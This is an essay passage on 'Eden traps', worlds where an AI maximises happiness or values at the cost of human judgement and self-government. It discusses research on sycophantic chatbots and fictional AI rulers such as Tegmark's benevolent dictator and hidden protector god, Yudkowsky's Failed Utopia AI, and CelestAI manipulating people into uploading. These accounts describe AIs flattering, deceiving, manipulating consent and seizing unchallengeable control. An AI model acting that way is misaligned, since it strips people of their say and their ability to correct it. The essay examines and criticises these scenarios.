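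These results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different comparisons. Someone with a mildly sycophantic adviser may decide better than she would alone, but worse than she would with a franker adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann found signs of this too, since making the AI more sycophantic weakened its depolarising effect. The comparison with a franker adviser matters more here, because that is what people lose when developers train for approval. Polarisation is also an imperfect measure of judgement. If everyone deferred to the same AI, their decisions would become less polarised without anyone thinking more independently.

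### Loneliness and dependence over longer periods

A chatbot may do little harm in a single conversation but make people dependent over months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the results of a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They then measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

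Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. If heavy use caused these outcomes, people were choosing more of something that was bad for them, and a developer who treated time spent as a sign of benefit would be mistaken. But Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may turn to chatbots more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether having one is better or worse than not.

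Later work has not settled whether heavier chatbot use makes people lonelier or lonelier people use chatbots more. 404 Media reports a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 people that also linked heavier use with greater loneliness. It also describes an experiment with new college students in which texting a random person had a significant effect on loneliness and using a chatbot did not. One possible cause of the link is that agreeable chatbots make talking to other people less appealing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that effect, from studies that compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. None of this research directly measures independent judgement, and emotional dependence is at most a warning that people may be giving up some of that judgement.

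### From chat assistants to Eden traps

GPT-4o's flattery was a proxy failure rather than an Eden trap, in which people would be truly happy. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, which doesn't mean the reply made them happier. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and cause distress.

Better measurement would bring assistants closer to a valid notion of happiness, but it would not necessarily protect users' judgement. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which resembles what Hibbard wanted his machines to value in 2005. An assistant trained this way would probably give less of the advice people come to regret. The training would do less to make it correct false beliefs that people remain content with, such as those of the Claude users whose conversations still scored above average. As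 an AI's measure of happiness improves, a larger share of its remaining harms will be ones that nobody complains about. This is partly conjecture, because nobody followed those users to see whether their false beliefs eventually made them miserable.

Today's chat assistants are not maximisers. OpenAI mixes approval with other reward signals, and its staff decide when to stop training and whether to release the result. An assistant does not control what its users read elsewhere, whom they see or whether they come back. Its optimisation stops far short of the final state in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, so the small harms researchers have measured neither confirm the theorem nor count against it.

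OpenAI could also reverse its mistake. It recognised the problem within three days, still had the previous version, and needed about 24 hours to restore it. This is roughly Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising the objective, and it worked because the model did not interfere. Some of the people in the Claude study may never recover the relationships or money they lost. But society can still notice such harms and change the assistants, which it could not do in an Eden trap. Sharma and colleagues distinguish what they measured from gradual disempowerment, a more permanent and structural loss of human influence.

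For these reasons, nobody can use the rates in these studies to estimate how likely an Eden trap is. The likelihood depends on whether someone builds an AI with happiness as its only goal and gives it enough power to lock in the result. Research on chat assistants can only help predict which goods such an AI would sacrifice, and whether the people in its care would notice.

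## Three paradises run by an AI

Research on chat assistants can show how people begin to lose their judgement, but not what life would be like after a powerful AI had rearranged the world. The physicist Max Tegmark sketched such a world in a book, Yudkowsky in a short story, and a writer who goes by Iceman in a novella. In all three, an AI takes charge and makes people better off by many ordinary measures, but people lose some or all of their self-government. Self-government is both personal (deciding how to live one's own life) and shared (having a say in what happens to everyone).

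Fiction can show that a combination of goods and losses is coherent. If an author can describe people who are healthy, undeceived and happy but have no say over their future, then happiness does not include having a say. This does not show that such a world is likely, because the author decides what the AI can do and how people react to it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has said of AI scenarios in general that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. Tegmark does not present his scenarios as forecasts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, he wants readers to ask what they want to happen instead of what will happen.

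### Tegmark's benevolent dictator

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve ways the world might turn out, depending on how people create AI and how it develops. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the one he calls "benevolent dictator". In this scenario, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is a good thing. The programmers told the AI to work out what a human utopia looks like by studying human behaviour, brains and genes, and then to bring it about. The AI arrived at a subtle definition of human flourishing that allows for people's different preferences.

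The AI divides the Earth into sectors, each with its own laws. A religious person can live in a sector that strictly enforces the rules of her faith. Someone else might spend a week in the knowledge sector, learning the laws of physics that the AI has discovered, and the weekend in the hedonistic sector. The AI has ended disease, poverty, crime and all other involuntary suffering in every sector. It also forbids people across the whole planet to harm others, make weapons, evade its surveillance or try to create a rival superintelligence.

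People therefore keep much control over their own lives, probably more than most people have now. But Tegmark writes that they have no freedom to shape their collective destiny. Some resent the surveillance or the ban on weapons, some want more children than the AI allows, and others find their lives hollow.

This loss comes from giving one agent unchallengeable power, together with a definition of flourishing that ranks collective self-rule low or leaves it out. A happiness objective is not the cause, because the AI aims at flourishing, which is much wider. Another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "gatekeeper", shows that an AI can have such power without that definition of flourishing. A gatekeeper AI also stops anyone from building a rival superintelligence, but otherwise it tends to let humans make their own future. The dictator could have stopped there too, but it went further because of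 its goal.

Tegmark's planet is not strictly an Eden trap, but it is a warning to anyone who hopes to avoid one by giving the AI a richer goal. The dictator's subjects also cannot correct its ethics. Bostrom has argued that an AI's moral code should ideally improve on ours, as ours improved on the codes of societies that practised slavery. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided for itself what was moral. Under a ruler no one can challenge, either the builders choose its ethics in advance or the AI chooses them later, and the residents have no say.

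### Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2"

The AI in Yudkowsky's story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (January 2009) does have a happiness objective. A man whom the story calls a wise fool wished only for people to be happy, because he thought that this wish contained all the others. Before his AI grew up, which took about three hours, he taught it that hard work does people more good than unearned wealth and that love matters more than possessions. He also gave it 107 precautions, including that it must never want to lie, to arrange people's lives from outside or to tamper with their minds.

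A married man named Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell and finds that his body is younger and that a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back. An extraordinarily beautiful woman is with him, conscious and five minutes old. The AI, which appears as a withered old person, explains that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but not as happy as possible. Changing that would require altering their minds, which it does not want to do. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created ideal partners for both. Stephen will not see his wife or daughter for a long time. The AI expects humanity to be considerably happier within about a week.

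People lose their families and any say in whether to lose them, but they keep nearly everything else that an Eden trap might take. Their minds are their own, the AI tells them the truth, and they have real work ahead, because the AI has left them no industry and they will have to rebuild science and technology themselves. The two losses are separate. Stephen Grass could have lost his wife, Helen, without being overruled if she had died in an accident or he had agreed to leave her.

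The problem here is the happiness objective. The AI knows exactly how people would have wanted the fool to program it, but tells Stephen that it "was not programmed to care". The fool deliberately left people's objections off the list of prohibitions because he knew that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. That is a sensible reason for an adviser to press a point, but not for it to overrule people. Leaving out their objections is the kind of omission described in the earlier sections, and 107 extra rules did not fix it.

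One precaution did give people some collective power over the AI, which would die if 90% of humanity asked for its death. By the time it speaks to Stephen, about 89.8% have asked, and his own request seems to help bring the figure to 90%. The AI vanishes, but everything it has done stays in place, so a vote that can stop an AI may come too late to undo its actions.

Because the AI dies, the people of Mars are free to run their own affairs, and they or their descendants may one day travel back to the others. In this respect the story is not a lasting Eden trap either. One reader suggested a more disturbing version, in which the total peaks below 90% and then falls as people grow comfortable and change their minds. That version would be an Eden trap. The AI would still rule, opposition would shrink every year, and nobody would have tampered with a mind or told a lie.

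### Iceman's "Friendship Is Optimal"

Iceman's 2012 novella is fan fiction based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, a games studio builds an AI version of the character Princess Celestia to run an official online game. Hanna, the head of the studio, gives this AI, CelestAI, one basic drive to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI promises that this will be "completely consensual". It persuades people to upload their minds to a computer and live as ponies in a virtual world.

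An AI told to satisfy people's values should treat them differently from one told to make them happy. If a mathematician cared more about proving theorems than about enjoying herself, the first AI would give her hard theorems to prove, along with the frustration of working on them. A happiness maximiser would give her theorems only if nothing else pleased her as much for the same resources. CelestAI is told to satisfy values, and people value many things besides happiness, so its objective covers much more of what they would miss if they lost it.

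Even so, people in the story lose their shared future almost completely. John David Pressman, who writes about AI and has built AI agents, notes in his recent essay *Varieties of Doom* that CelestAI generates a custom set of friends for each person. These friends are full people, with moral worth comparable to that of the human they befriend, but CelestAI creates them to be the perfect supporting cast for that human's life. Pressman suspects that people would resent spending all day with a being who was better than them at everything, so the new friends help them forget that CelestAI runs it all. Some people hope more broadly that humanity will live on an AI's generosity and invent ever more elaborate games. Pressman writes that much of the games' purpose is to distract people from having no independent destiny.

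Several features of CelestAI's objective contribute to this result, but the pursuit of happiness is not one of them. The words "through friendship and ponies" rule out most ways of living, whatever people value. The objective also concerns each person's values separately. Suppose one woman wants her city to remain a crowded port and another wants it to become a forest. In ordinary politics, they would argue, and at least one would be disappointed. CelestAI can satisfy both by giving each a private city, but then they no longer share one. A woman who valued arguing with real fellow citizens who could outvote her would be hard to satisfy unless the others wanted the same thing.

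Widening the objective from happiness to satisfied values therefore protects the mathematician better than it protects the citizen, though perhaps not fully. Muehlhauser and Helm feared that an AI serving people's desires might find it easier to change those desires than to fulfil them. Beings outside the objective have no protection. TV Tropes lists among the story's frightening elements what happens to planets with their own intelligent life when CelestAI harvests their resources.

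Iceman no longer regards the novella as a guide to the future. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), written for the novella's eleventh anniversary, he says nothing anyone had built looked like CelestAI. In his view, neither the Go-playing program AlphaGo nor the language model GPT was an agent or had a utility function, in the sense of a formal score that the system tries to maximise. Pressman thinks this retraction was premature. But he also thinks a paradise under one AI's care looks increasingly unlikely, partly because progress in AI seems to depend more on computing power than on a brilliant design that could improve itself overnight.

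### Control that nobody misses

Tegmark's "protector god" scenario also tests whether control matters only because people hate feeling powerless. In it, a superintelligent AI hides its existence, gives people the illusion of control, and works behind the scenes to make sure that things turn out well, so nobody feels ruled. If the feeling is all that matters, this fixes everything that was wrong with the dictator. But if it matters whether people are really in control, they still lack control and are now deceived as well.

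Pressman is sceptical of Yudkowsky's view that it would be horrible if some greater power moved people about for their own good. He argues that something already moves them, because each decision follows from earlier events by the laws of physics. He sees no reason to accept every constraint from below the level of conscious thought as natural while calling every constraint from above it tyranny. He agrees that feeling coerced is awful, and would rather protect people from that feeling than insist that their choices are the moral centre of the universe.

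His argument works against anyone who thinks that control requires choices without causes. But on a more modest view, people control an outcome to the extent that it would have been different if they had wanted something different. Physics is compatible with this kind of control. Stephen's love for Helen was one of the physical causes of his staying married to her, and if he had loved someone else, his life would have gone differently. After the AI takes over, it separates them however much he loves her.

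The same idea explains what a democracy has that Tegmark's planet lacks. If most voters in a democracy wanted an end to surveillance, they could elect people to end it, even though a single voter almost never changes the result of an election. On Tegmark's planet, surveillance would continue even if every resident objected. CelestAI is a harder case because its subjects' values affect almost every detail of their worlds. By this measure they have enormous personal control, but they have no control over whether CelestAI should run everything.

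None of this shows that control is good in itself. A hedonist can accept the definition and still say that people would not need control under a ruler that was neither selfish nor ignorant.

### Consent from people whose answers the AI can shape

CelestAI's promise of consent should make it less objectionable than the AI that kidnapped Stephen, but how much less depends on how it gets that consent. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI understands human psychology so well, and gains so much influence over the real world, that it can arrange events to make almost anyone agree to upload, however reluctant. The wiki's example is Lars, a character whom CelestAI manipulates into agreeing.

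Predicting that someone will consent does not undermine their consent. A woman may know that her husband will say yes to coffee, but the choice is still his. Consent becomes doubtful when someone chooses the circumstances to produce the answer. A surgeon who explains an operation and expects her patient to agree is informing him. If she waits until he is frightened and his family is out of the room, she is managing him, even if everything she tells him is true.

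Consent can be evidence that a choice is good for the person who makes it, but it becomes weaker evidence as an AI gets better at obtaining it. Suppose that 80% of the patients who would benefit from an operation agree to it, as do 20% of those who would not. An observer who initially puts the chance that a patient would benefit at 50% should raise it to 80% when the patient agrees. Now suppose that an AI can get agreement from 99% of the people who would benefit from uploading and 98% of those who would not. When one of these people agrees, the observer should raise her estimate from 50% to only 50.3%.

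Consent can also make it acceptable to do something to people that is not good for them, because they are entitled to make bad choices. A defender of CelestAI could add that parents, friends and advertisers shape people's answers all the time, and nobody treats every resulting choice as void. That is true, but people can usually get away from an advertiser, ask a friend with no stake in the matter, or take a year to think. An AI that shapes events on a large scale can affect what the friend says and what happens during the year.

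Even honest consent from each person would not amount to a collective decision. Suppose everyone in a town of a thousand people may upload or stay. The doctor goes, then the baker and half the teachers, each for good reasons. The school closes, and staying becomes a little worse for everybody else, so more people leave. The last residents may agree to upload mainly because the town they wanted to stay in no longer exists. Each departure was voluntary, but the residents never decided together to empty the town, and they might have voted against it. The novella's civilisation collapses in roughly this way around the people who have not uploaded.

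### Approval after the fact

Defenders of a paradise may argue that the people in it will later approve of it. If Stephen is glad in ten years that the AI moved him to Mars, perhaps his horror on the first night was a mistake. People often come to appreciate things that were forced on them. Many adults are grateful that their parents made them go to school, and someone who fled a war unwillingly may later love the country that took her in.

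But an AI can also make people grateful without earning it. If people are uploaded, it can change their wishes directly. It can also leave their minds alone and change everything around them, as Yudkowsky's AI did. One reader of the story found this the most horrifying part, because by the time the men and women had invented spacecraft, they would be too happy to want to reunite, and nobody can stay miserable on purpose for twenty years, even to protect what they now care about most.

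Someone's later approval of a change is some evidence that it was good for them if they might not have approved. A former pupil who is glad of her schooling can compare it with other childhoods, and some former pupils are not glad of theirs. Suppose instead that an AI could have sent Stephen to Mars, given him a life of prayer or removed his wish for company, and that he would have been grateful ten years later in each case. Then his gratitude for Mars is no reason to think Mars was better than the other two. He may really be better off, but that claim would need a different basis, such as how happy he is.

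Another reader tried to avoid this problem by choosing a different judge. He proposed wishing for a future in which he would not regret the wish, as judged by the person he was when he made it, informed about what was coming. Removing his capacity for regret would not satisfy this wish, because the judge is the unaltered man. A further reader pointed out that informing him would be difficult. No human could understand every aspect of the far future, so the AI would have to rely on the judgment of a copy of him with greatly expanded powers of thought. Someone would then have to decide which of his traits the copy could lose while still speaking for him, and if the AI decided that, it would again influence the answer. Also, a future he would never regret might be one that everyone else regretted.

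The wish is still better than later approval alone. It would have stopped the AI from moving Stephen to Mars, because the AI admitted it could already predict every argument he would make against the move.

### The case for living there

Many people alive today are poor, ill or afraid, and have little control over their lives. A woman who works fourteen hours a day under a government she cannot vote out has little self-government to lose. On Tegmark's planet she would be healthy and safe, and could choose to live in any of several sectors with quite different laws. She could rightly prefer that life to her present one even if she thinks self-government is good in itself, because she would have more of it there.

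Many thoughtful people regard such worlds as good outcomes. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe a future in which AIs act towards people "like benevolent gods" and supply unlimited abundance. They contrast this "AI utopia" with a future in which AI destroys humanity. *My favorite depiction of utopia* lists both "Failed Utopia #4-2" and the novella "Friendship Is Optimal" as utopian or nearly utopian worlds. TV Tropes reports that some readers of the novella had to be told that Iceman meant it as cosmic horror. Pressman says it is nominally a horror story but mainly makes readers want to live in its world.

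Fans of the stories may be unusual people, but their reaction also shows how much readers' view of a world depends on when the story is set. Yudkowsky's story ends on Stephen's first night, when he has lost his family and gained only a younger body. A story that opened a year later, with Stephen busy, healthy and in love, would probably leave a different impression of the same world.

Defenders can also compare these worlds with the alternatives. A post on a forum for the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting, shares the title of Iceman's novella, *Friendship is Optimal*. It argues that the novella's humans were absurdly lucky, because most of them survive as recognisable descendants of their earlier selves, with their values satisfied, when the AI's builders could easily have made something far worse. The post still favours tighter rules on consent. A reader of Yudkowsky's story similarly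 argued, in economic terms, that the new world may be a large Kaldor–Hicks improvement, in which the winners gain enough that they could in principle compensate the losers, though it is not a Pareto improvement, which would leave nobody worse off.

Kaldor–Hicks improvements do not require anyone to pay the compensation, and it is hard to see what could compensate a man for losing his daughter. The test also counts losing a say as one more loss to weigh against the gains, whereas some people think that nobody may impose such a bargain on them, however large the gains. They can still admit that the bargain makes the world a better place to live.

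The woman working fourteen hours a day can also compare the dictator's world with the gatekeeper's. She might prefer the gatekeeper's, since an AI that could end poverty for its subjects could presumably do so and leave them in charge. Tegmark acknowledges that humanity progresses more slowly under a gatekeeper than it would if the AI used all its abilities. People would presumably go on dying of diseases that the dictator would have cured. Someone who chooses the gatekeeper has to think that running their own affairs is worth some of those deaths, and a parent whose child has one of the diseases may reasonably disagree.

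## Worlds in which human growth ends

An AI could let people vote, travel and raise their families as they liked, yet prevent anyone from ever understanding or achieving more than people can today. People would have lost growth, a lasting increase in abilities and understanding, within one life or over generations. Growth that continued long enough might lead to apotheosis, in which humans or their successors develop into beings with far greater capacities than people have now.

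In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the government forbids growth because it threatens happiness. Bostrom later classed this world as a "crunch", one of his types of existential disaster. In the "solved world" of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), people may grow as much as they like, but nobody needs them to. Comparing the two helps to distinguish the losses caused by a happiness objective from those people would face in any world where machines do everything better.

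### Mustapha Mond's bargain

Huxley's World State grows embryos in bottles, sorts them into castes and stunts the lower ones. It trains children in their sleep to like the lives they will lead, and gives adults soma, a drug that removes distress. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, defends this system to John, "the Savage", who grew up outside it, reading Shakespeare on a reservation in New Mexico.

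John asks why the state bans *Othello*. Mond replies that nobody would understand the play or be able to write another like it, because tragedy depends on social instability. His citizens want only things they can have, and they get them. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that audiences can feel as well as watch, but says that people must give it up to have stability.

Mond gives up science for the same reason. Any discovery might change how people live, and change makes them restless. He was a good physicist until his superiors caught him doing unauthorised research. They offered him exile on an island, where he could have continued his research, or a path to becoming a Controller, and he chose the latter. He says that people stopped caring about truth and beauty when anthrax bombs were falling on them, and that after the war they would accept any control in return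 for a quiet life.

Mond also describes two experiments. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, the highest caste, and left them to govern themselves. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to resume governing. In Ireland, the state cut the working day to four hours, but people became restless and took more soma, so it now leaves thousands of labour-saving inventions unused. These fictional experiments show that Mond has reasons for his policies and is not simply a tyrant.

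Mond also does not believe that happiness is all that matters. Earlier in the novel, he suppresses a biology paper because it might persuade readers that life's purpose is to enlarge knowledge or refine consciousness, which he thinks is quite possibly true. Like the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2", he understands what he is leaving out.

John answers that he doesn't want comfort. The state gives everyone a monthly treatment that has all the bodily effects of fear and rage without the inconvenience, and John says he likes the inconvenience. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond says that John is claiming "the right to be unhappy", along with the right to get cancer, go hungry and catch typhoid, and after a long silence John says he claims them all.

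John's answer is moving, but he concedes too much to Mond by accepting that people can have poetry only if they also have typhoid. Many countries have nearly eliminated typhoid and still produce poetry. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley wrote that if he rewrote the book, he would offer John a third choice besides the World State and the reservation.

### A deeper happiness

Readers may dislike Mond's world simply because its happiness is so shallow. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, describes the fear that the title Brave New World now evokes as fear of a society engineered to "joyless joy". Several of Huxley's characters are not even content. Bernard Marx is always dissatisfied, and Helmholtz Watson, who writes slogans for a living, senses that he could write something better. If readers object because people in this world aren't really happy, then Mond has misunderstood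 happiness, and the novel is little help in judging whether growth matters.

To test whether growth matters in itself, imagine an AI that improves on the society Mond runs in *Brave New World*. It abolishes the castes, the soma and the stunting. People live for two centuries in good health, love each other deeply, and can master any subject as well as the greatest figures in history did. But the AI has noticed that new ideas unsettle people, so it allows none. A cellist spends eighty years learning to play as well as anyone ever has, and her great-granddaughter does the same, with the same scores. Physics students learn everything that physicists knew when the AI took over, and the AI stops them from discovering anything more.

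The cellist grows a great deal during her life, but in her world humanity as a whole no longer adds to what it can understand, make or become. In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman gives a reason to think that part of this loss is unimportant. He grew up believing that making a discovery was one of the ways a life could go well, but he no longer thinks that being first matters. If an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had been any worse, because he still saved all those people. For Lederman, the value of a discovery lies in the joy, understanding or practical benefit it brings.

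If he is right, the cellist's world is no worse just because nobody there is ever the first to discover something. The AI could also supply the practical benefits by curing diseases without explaining how. But Lederman thinks some understanding is plausibly good in itself, even when someone or something else understood it before us, and in this world there are truths that no person will ever understand.

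A hedonist will ask whether greater understanding would make anybody happier. If so, a happiness maximiser has a reason to teach people more, and if not, the hedonist sees no loss. Similarly, if beings with greater capacities could be happier, the AI might well enhance its subjects. It would increase their capacity for enjoyment, but it would improve their other abilities only as far as this made them happier.

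### Bostrom's solved world

Bostrom's book assumes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Bostrom calls most earlier utopias "shallow" because they still have scarcity and sickness, though society handles them better. In a solved world, no practical purpose requires human effort, a condition Bostrom calls "post-instrumental". Technology can also reshape human nature.

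Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, describes Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom considers it a relatively superficial problem, which people could solve by developing a culture of hobbies, art, conversation and sport. Deep redundancy extends to those activities as well. Nobody needs to exercise if tiny machines can condition their body overnight, and nobody needs to study if an AI can edit knowledge directly into their brain. Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, concludes that anyone who still used books and problems to learn would be a masochist. Even raising children might become redundant. Lederman recounts Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might hand the task to a robot that never lost its temper.

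In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. People have to earn the rent and brush their teeth, and he wonders what would give their lives structure if they didn't have to. He is still optimistic, and The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility.

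The innermost layer is pleasure, which Bostrom calls intellectually uninteresting but perhaps the most important of all. Around it he puts experience texture, such as taking pleasure in beauty or in understanding a truth, so that people enjoy more than a blank bliss. He then adds activities that are worth doing for their own sake, and artificial purposes that give people a reason to do them. His example is golf, where the aim is to get a ball into eighteen holes using only a club. Because that restriction is part of the goal, a player can't achieve it by asking a machine to drop the ball in, and so technology can't make the player redundant.

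The outermost defence is "sociocultural entanglement", which Bostrom thinks can supply purposes that nobody invented just to have something to do. If a man wants a scarf that his sister knitted herself, and she wants him to have it, a machine can't knit it for her. Traditions can work the same way, since people might not count a ritual as continuing if robots performed it. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, and today's emergencies to the sun that keeps people from seeing them.

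Some of these defences are stronger than others. The brother's wish gives his sister a real reason to knit if he would have wanted the scarf anyway. If he adopts the wish only to keep her busy, her purpose is as artificial as a golfer's. Bostrom admits the simplest version is a bit "hokey", but he thinks subtler ones are common. Examples such as a wedding speech or a promise to a dying parent suggest he is right.

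According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people in a solved world could hardly do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. He also suggests that wonderful experiences could make up for any shortage of meaning. Hammerton sees a larger gap here, because this would require an account of how to weigh the different goods in a life against each other, and the book doesn't defend one.

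Perhaps people would not miss purpose much. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) criticises Bostrom for writing for people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and someone who lived for millions of years would probably feel differently about it.

### What the comparison shows about purpose

Nobody in Bostrom's world has given an AI the objective of maximising happiness, yet people there still lose the sense that others need them. This part of the loss therefore comes from having machines that can do everything better than people and will do it, not from the happiness objective.

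In *Brave New World*, the World Controller Mustapha Mond keeps people doing work that others need because he thinks idleness would make them miserable. An AI that maximised happiness might do the same, although others would need the work only because the AI refused to do it.

| World | Do others need people's work? | Can people grow beyond today's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | Yes, because the state holds back inventions | No |
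| The cellist's world | Only if the AI finds that this makes them happier | No |
| Bostrom's solved world | Rarely | Yes |

The comparison is imperfect. Even with abundant resources, an AI that valued purpose could leave people some real problems to solve, though if these included diseases, people would die. People in a solved world might also agree to limit what machines do for them, whereas a happiness maximiser would let them do so only if it made them happier. Still, the two clearest differences between the worlds are whether people can grow and whether they can change their minds about it.

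Lederman thinks that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself, so a world without it would lack something of value. But he rejects the pessimists' view that nothing could make up for the loss. He argues that most jobs are worse than philosophers tend to remember, and that love, friendship and great art could more than compensate. He also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's diseases because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

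Lederman's own feeling is closer to grief. In the Italian valley where his wife grew up, the local dialects are dying, along with their many words for chestnuts and their names for every stretch of the path to the summer pastures. The loss is real, but the old people don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects people to find purpose in projects that serve no practical need, like learning a piano piece or skiing to the South Pole. A commenter, Jason Polak, objected that only sheltered academics could find such projects enough. Lederman replied that academics may be worse at this than most people, because they love their jobs.

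Scripter (2026) thinks, in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, that pointing to other sources of meaning offers too little comfort to people who lose their work. In present societies, people without jobs may also lose status, a daily routine and much of their social life. Someone whose identity formed over thirty years as a long-haul trucker cannot simply decide to care as much about gardening, even if gardening is the better activity. New commitments take years to form, and some people never form them.

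Scripter limits this argument to the period in which machines are displacing workers but society still revolves around work. He accepts that people in a mature post-work society could lead meaningful lives. The harm he identifies is therefore serious but temporary, and it could happen whether or not an AI is designed to maximise happiness.

His account of meaning also makes the cellist's world harder to criticise. If commitments built up over many years give a life meaning, the great-granddaughter's life has plenty. This is still true if the commitments must also be to something worthwhile, since playing the cello superbly surely qualifies. Anyone who thinks she has lost something must therefore point to a good other than meaning.

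Lederman's deepest dread is that the projects of superintelligent machines will be as incomprehensible to him as human projects are to a cockroach. Today he can follow enough of science and art to feel part of a common effort, and he expects to lose that. Growth could restore it, because people with greater capacities might be able to follow the machines' work or even join in, but nobody in the cellist's world could ever catch up. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* argues that Bostrom's book pays oddly little attention to the possibility of such growth, since people who lived to see a world with superintelligent machines would want to change.

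### Growth as a good in itself

Perfectionists hold that developing and exercising high capacities is good in itself, whether or not it is pleasant. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka sets out a version with roots in Aristotle, in which the best life is one that highly develops the properties that make up human nature. These include physical powers and the abilities to form well-grounded beliefs and carry out complex plans. On this view, a mathematician who proves a hard theorem gains something even if she hates doing it.

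One reason to accept perfectionism comes from a case in Thomas Nagel's 1970 essay "Death". A brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the condition of a contented infant. He has everything he now wants, but most people think that something terrible has happened to him. Hedonists can reply that most people are picturing the adult pleasures he has lost or the sorrow of his family. If they instead imagined that he was as happy as before and that nobody else suffered, perhaps they would stop pitying him. This is hard to test, because people may not be able to keep those assumptions firmly in mind.

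Hurka's kind of perfectionism counts strongly against Mond, who damages embryos so that they won't develop human capacities. It has less force against the AI in the cellist's world, where people reach the highest human level in whatever they choose, because becoming something other than human is not obviously a way to perfect one's human nature. To count the lack of apotheosis as a loss, a perfectionist has to value capacities such as understanding and creativity wherever they occur and however far they extend.

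Bostrom gave a more direct argument in his 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". He defines a posthuman as a being whose capacity for healthy life, cognition or emotion is far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. Most people would like a little more health, a clearer memory or a greater ability to enjoy music and love their friends. Bostrom imagines someone gradually getting such improvements over a life of centuries and finding each one worth having. He has also argued that humans may be unable to appreciate what posthumans would value, just as chimpanzees cannot appreciate philosophy.

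The chimpanzee comparison makes it plausible that there are goods nobody can yet imagine, but it doesn't show how valuable they are. The gradual argument is also weaker than it looks, because Bostrom needs to show that the changes are good when added together as well as one at a time. For example, a man who moved one street further from his friends every month might not mind any single move but still end up alone in another town.

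In his 2008 essay "Amputation of Destiny", Yudkowsky considered how people might miss out on such growth without anyone forbidding it. He discussed the Culture, a utopian society in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy, attractive and free, and vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and cities. The people usually live for about four hundred years and then choose to die, and they don't seem to become cleverer as they age. Yudkowsky thinks they ought to be growing into Minds themselves, at a pace that is good for them.

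But his main complaint is that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have defeated the White Witch without the children who are supposed to be the heroes. The Culture justifies its easy life by doing good works in other civilisations, but the Minds could do these better, and good works can't give life a lasting meaning if the Culture might run out of people to rescue. Yudkowsky asks whether readers who already had the Culture's health, wealth and prospects of growth would also want superintelligent beings competing with them. He suggests keeping such beings away from human affairs, at least at first, or giving people emotions that let them live happily alongside beings far more capable than they are.

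Some readers of the essay said they would welcome the company of Minds, and one asked to be sent to the Culture straight away. Another pointed out that if people can grow into Minds, someone will want to do it immediately, and everyone else will then be overshadowed by a former neighbour. Yudkowsky replied that time might run at different speeds for different people, so nobody would have to hurry to keep up.

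Humans could be overshadowed or no longer needed in any world with superintelligent beings, but their growth would not necessarily end. If most people in a solved world prefer comfort, humanity may stay roughly as it is for a very long time, but a restless minority or the next generation can still choose to grow. An AI that kept people happy by preventing growth would permanently take away that choice.

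### The case for staying human

Critics of radical enhancement think that it would itself destroy human goods. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that experiences and ways of living that one species rightly values may have no value for another. If so, humans who became posthuman could lose much of what they now have good reason to care about, and what they gained might not be good for them as they are now. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he accepts moderate improvements but argues that past a certain point, a greater capacity can be worth less to us. A runner values a marathon partly because of what it demands of a human body. If she had artificial legs that covered the distance in five minutes, she might no longer have any reason to run it.

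Martha Nussbaum makes a related argument in her essay "Transcending Humanity". In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus immortality if he stays with her, and he chooses to go home to his mortal wife. Nussbaum thinks readers can understand his choice because many human excellences depend on human limits. Courage, for instance, requires having something to lose, so an immortal being would have far less need for it.

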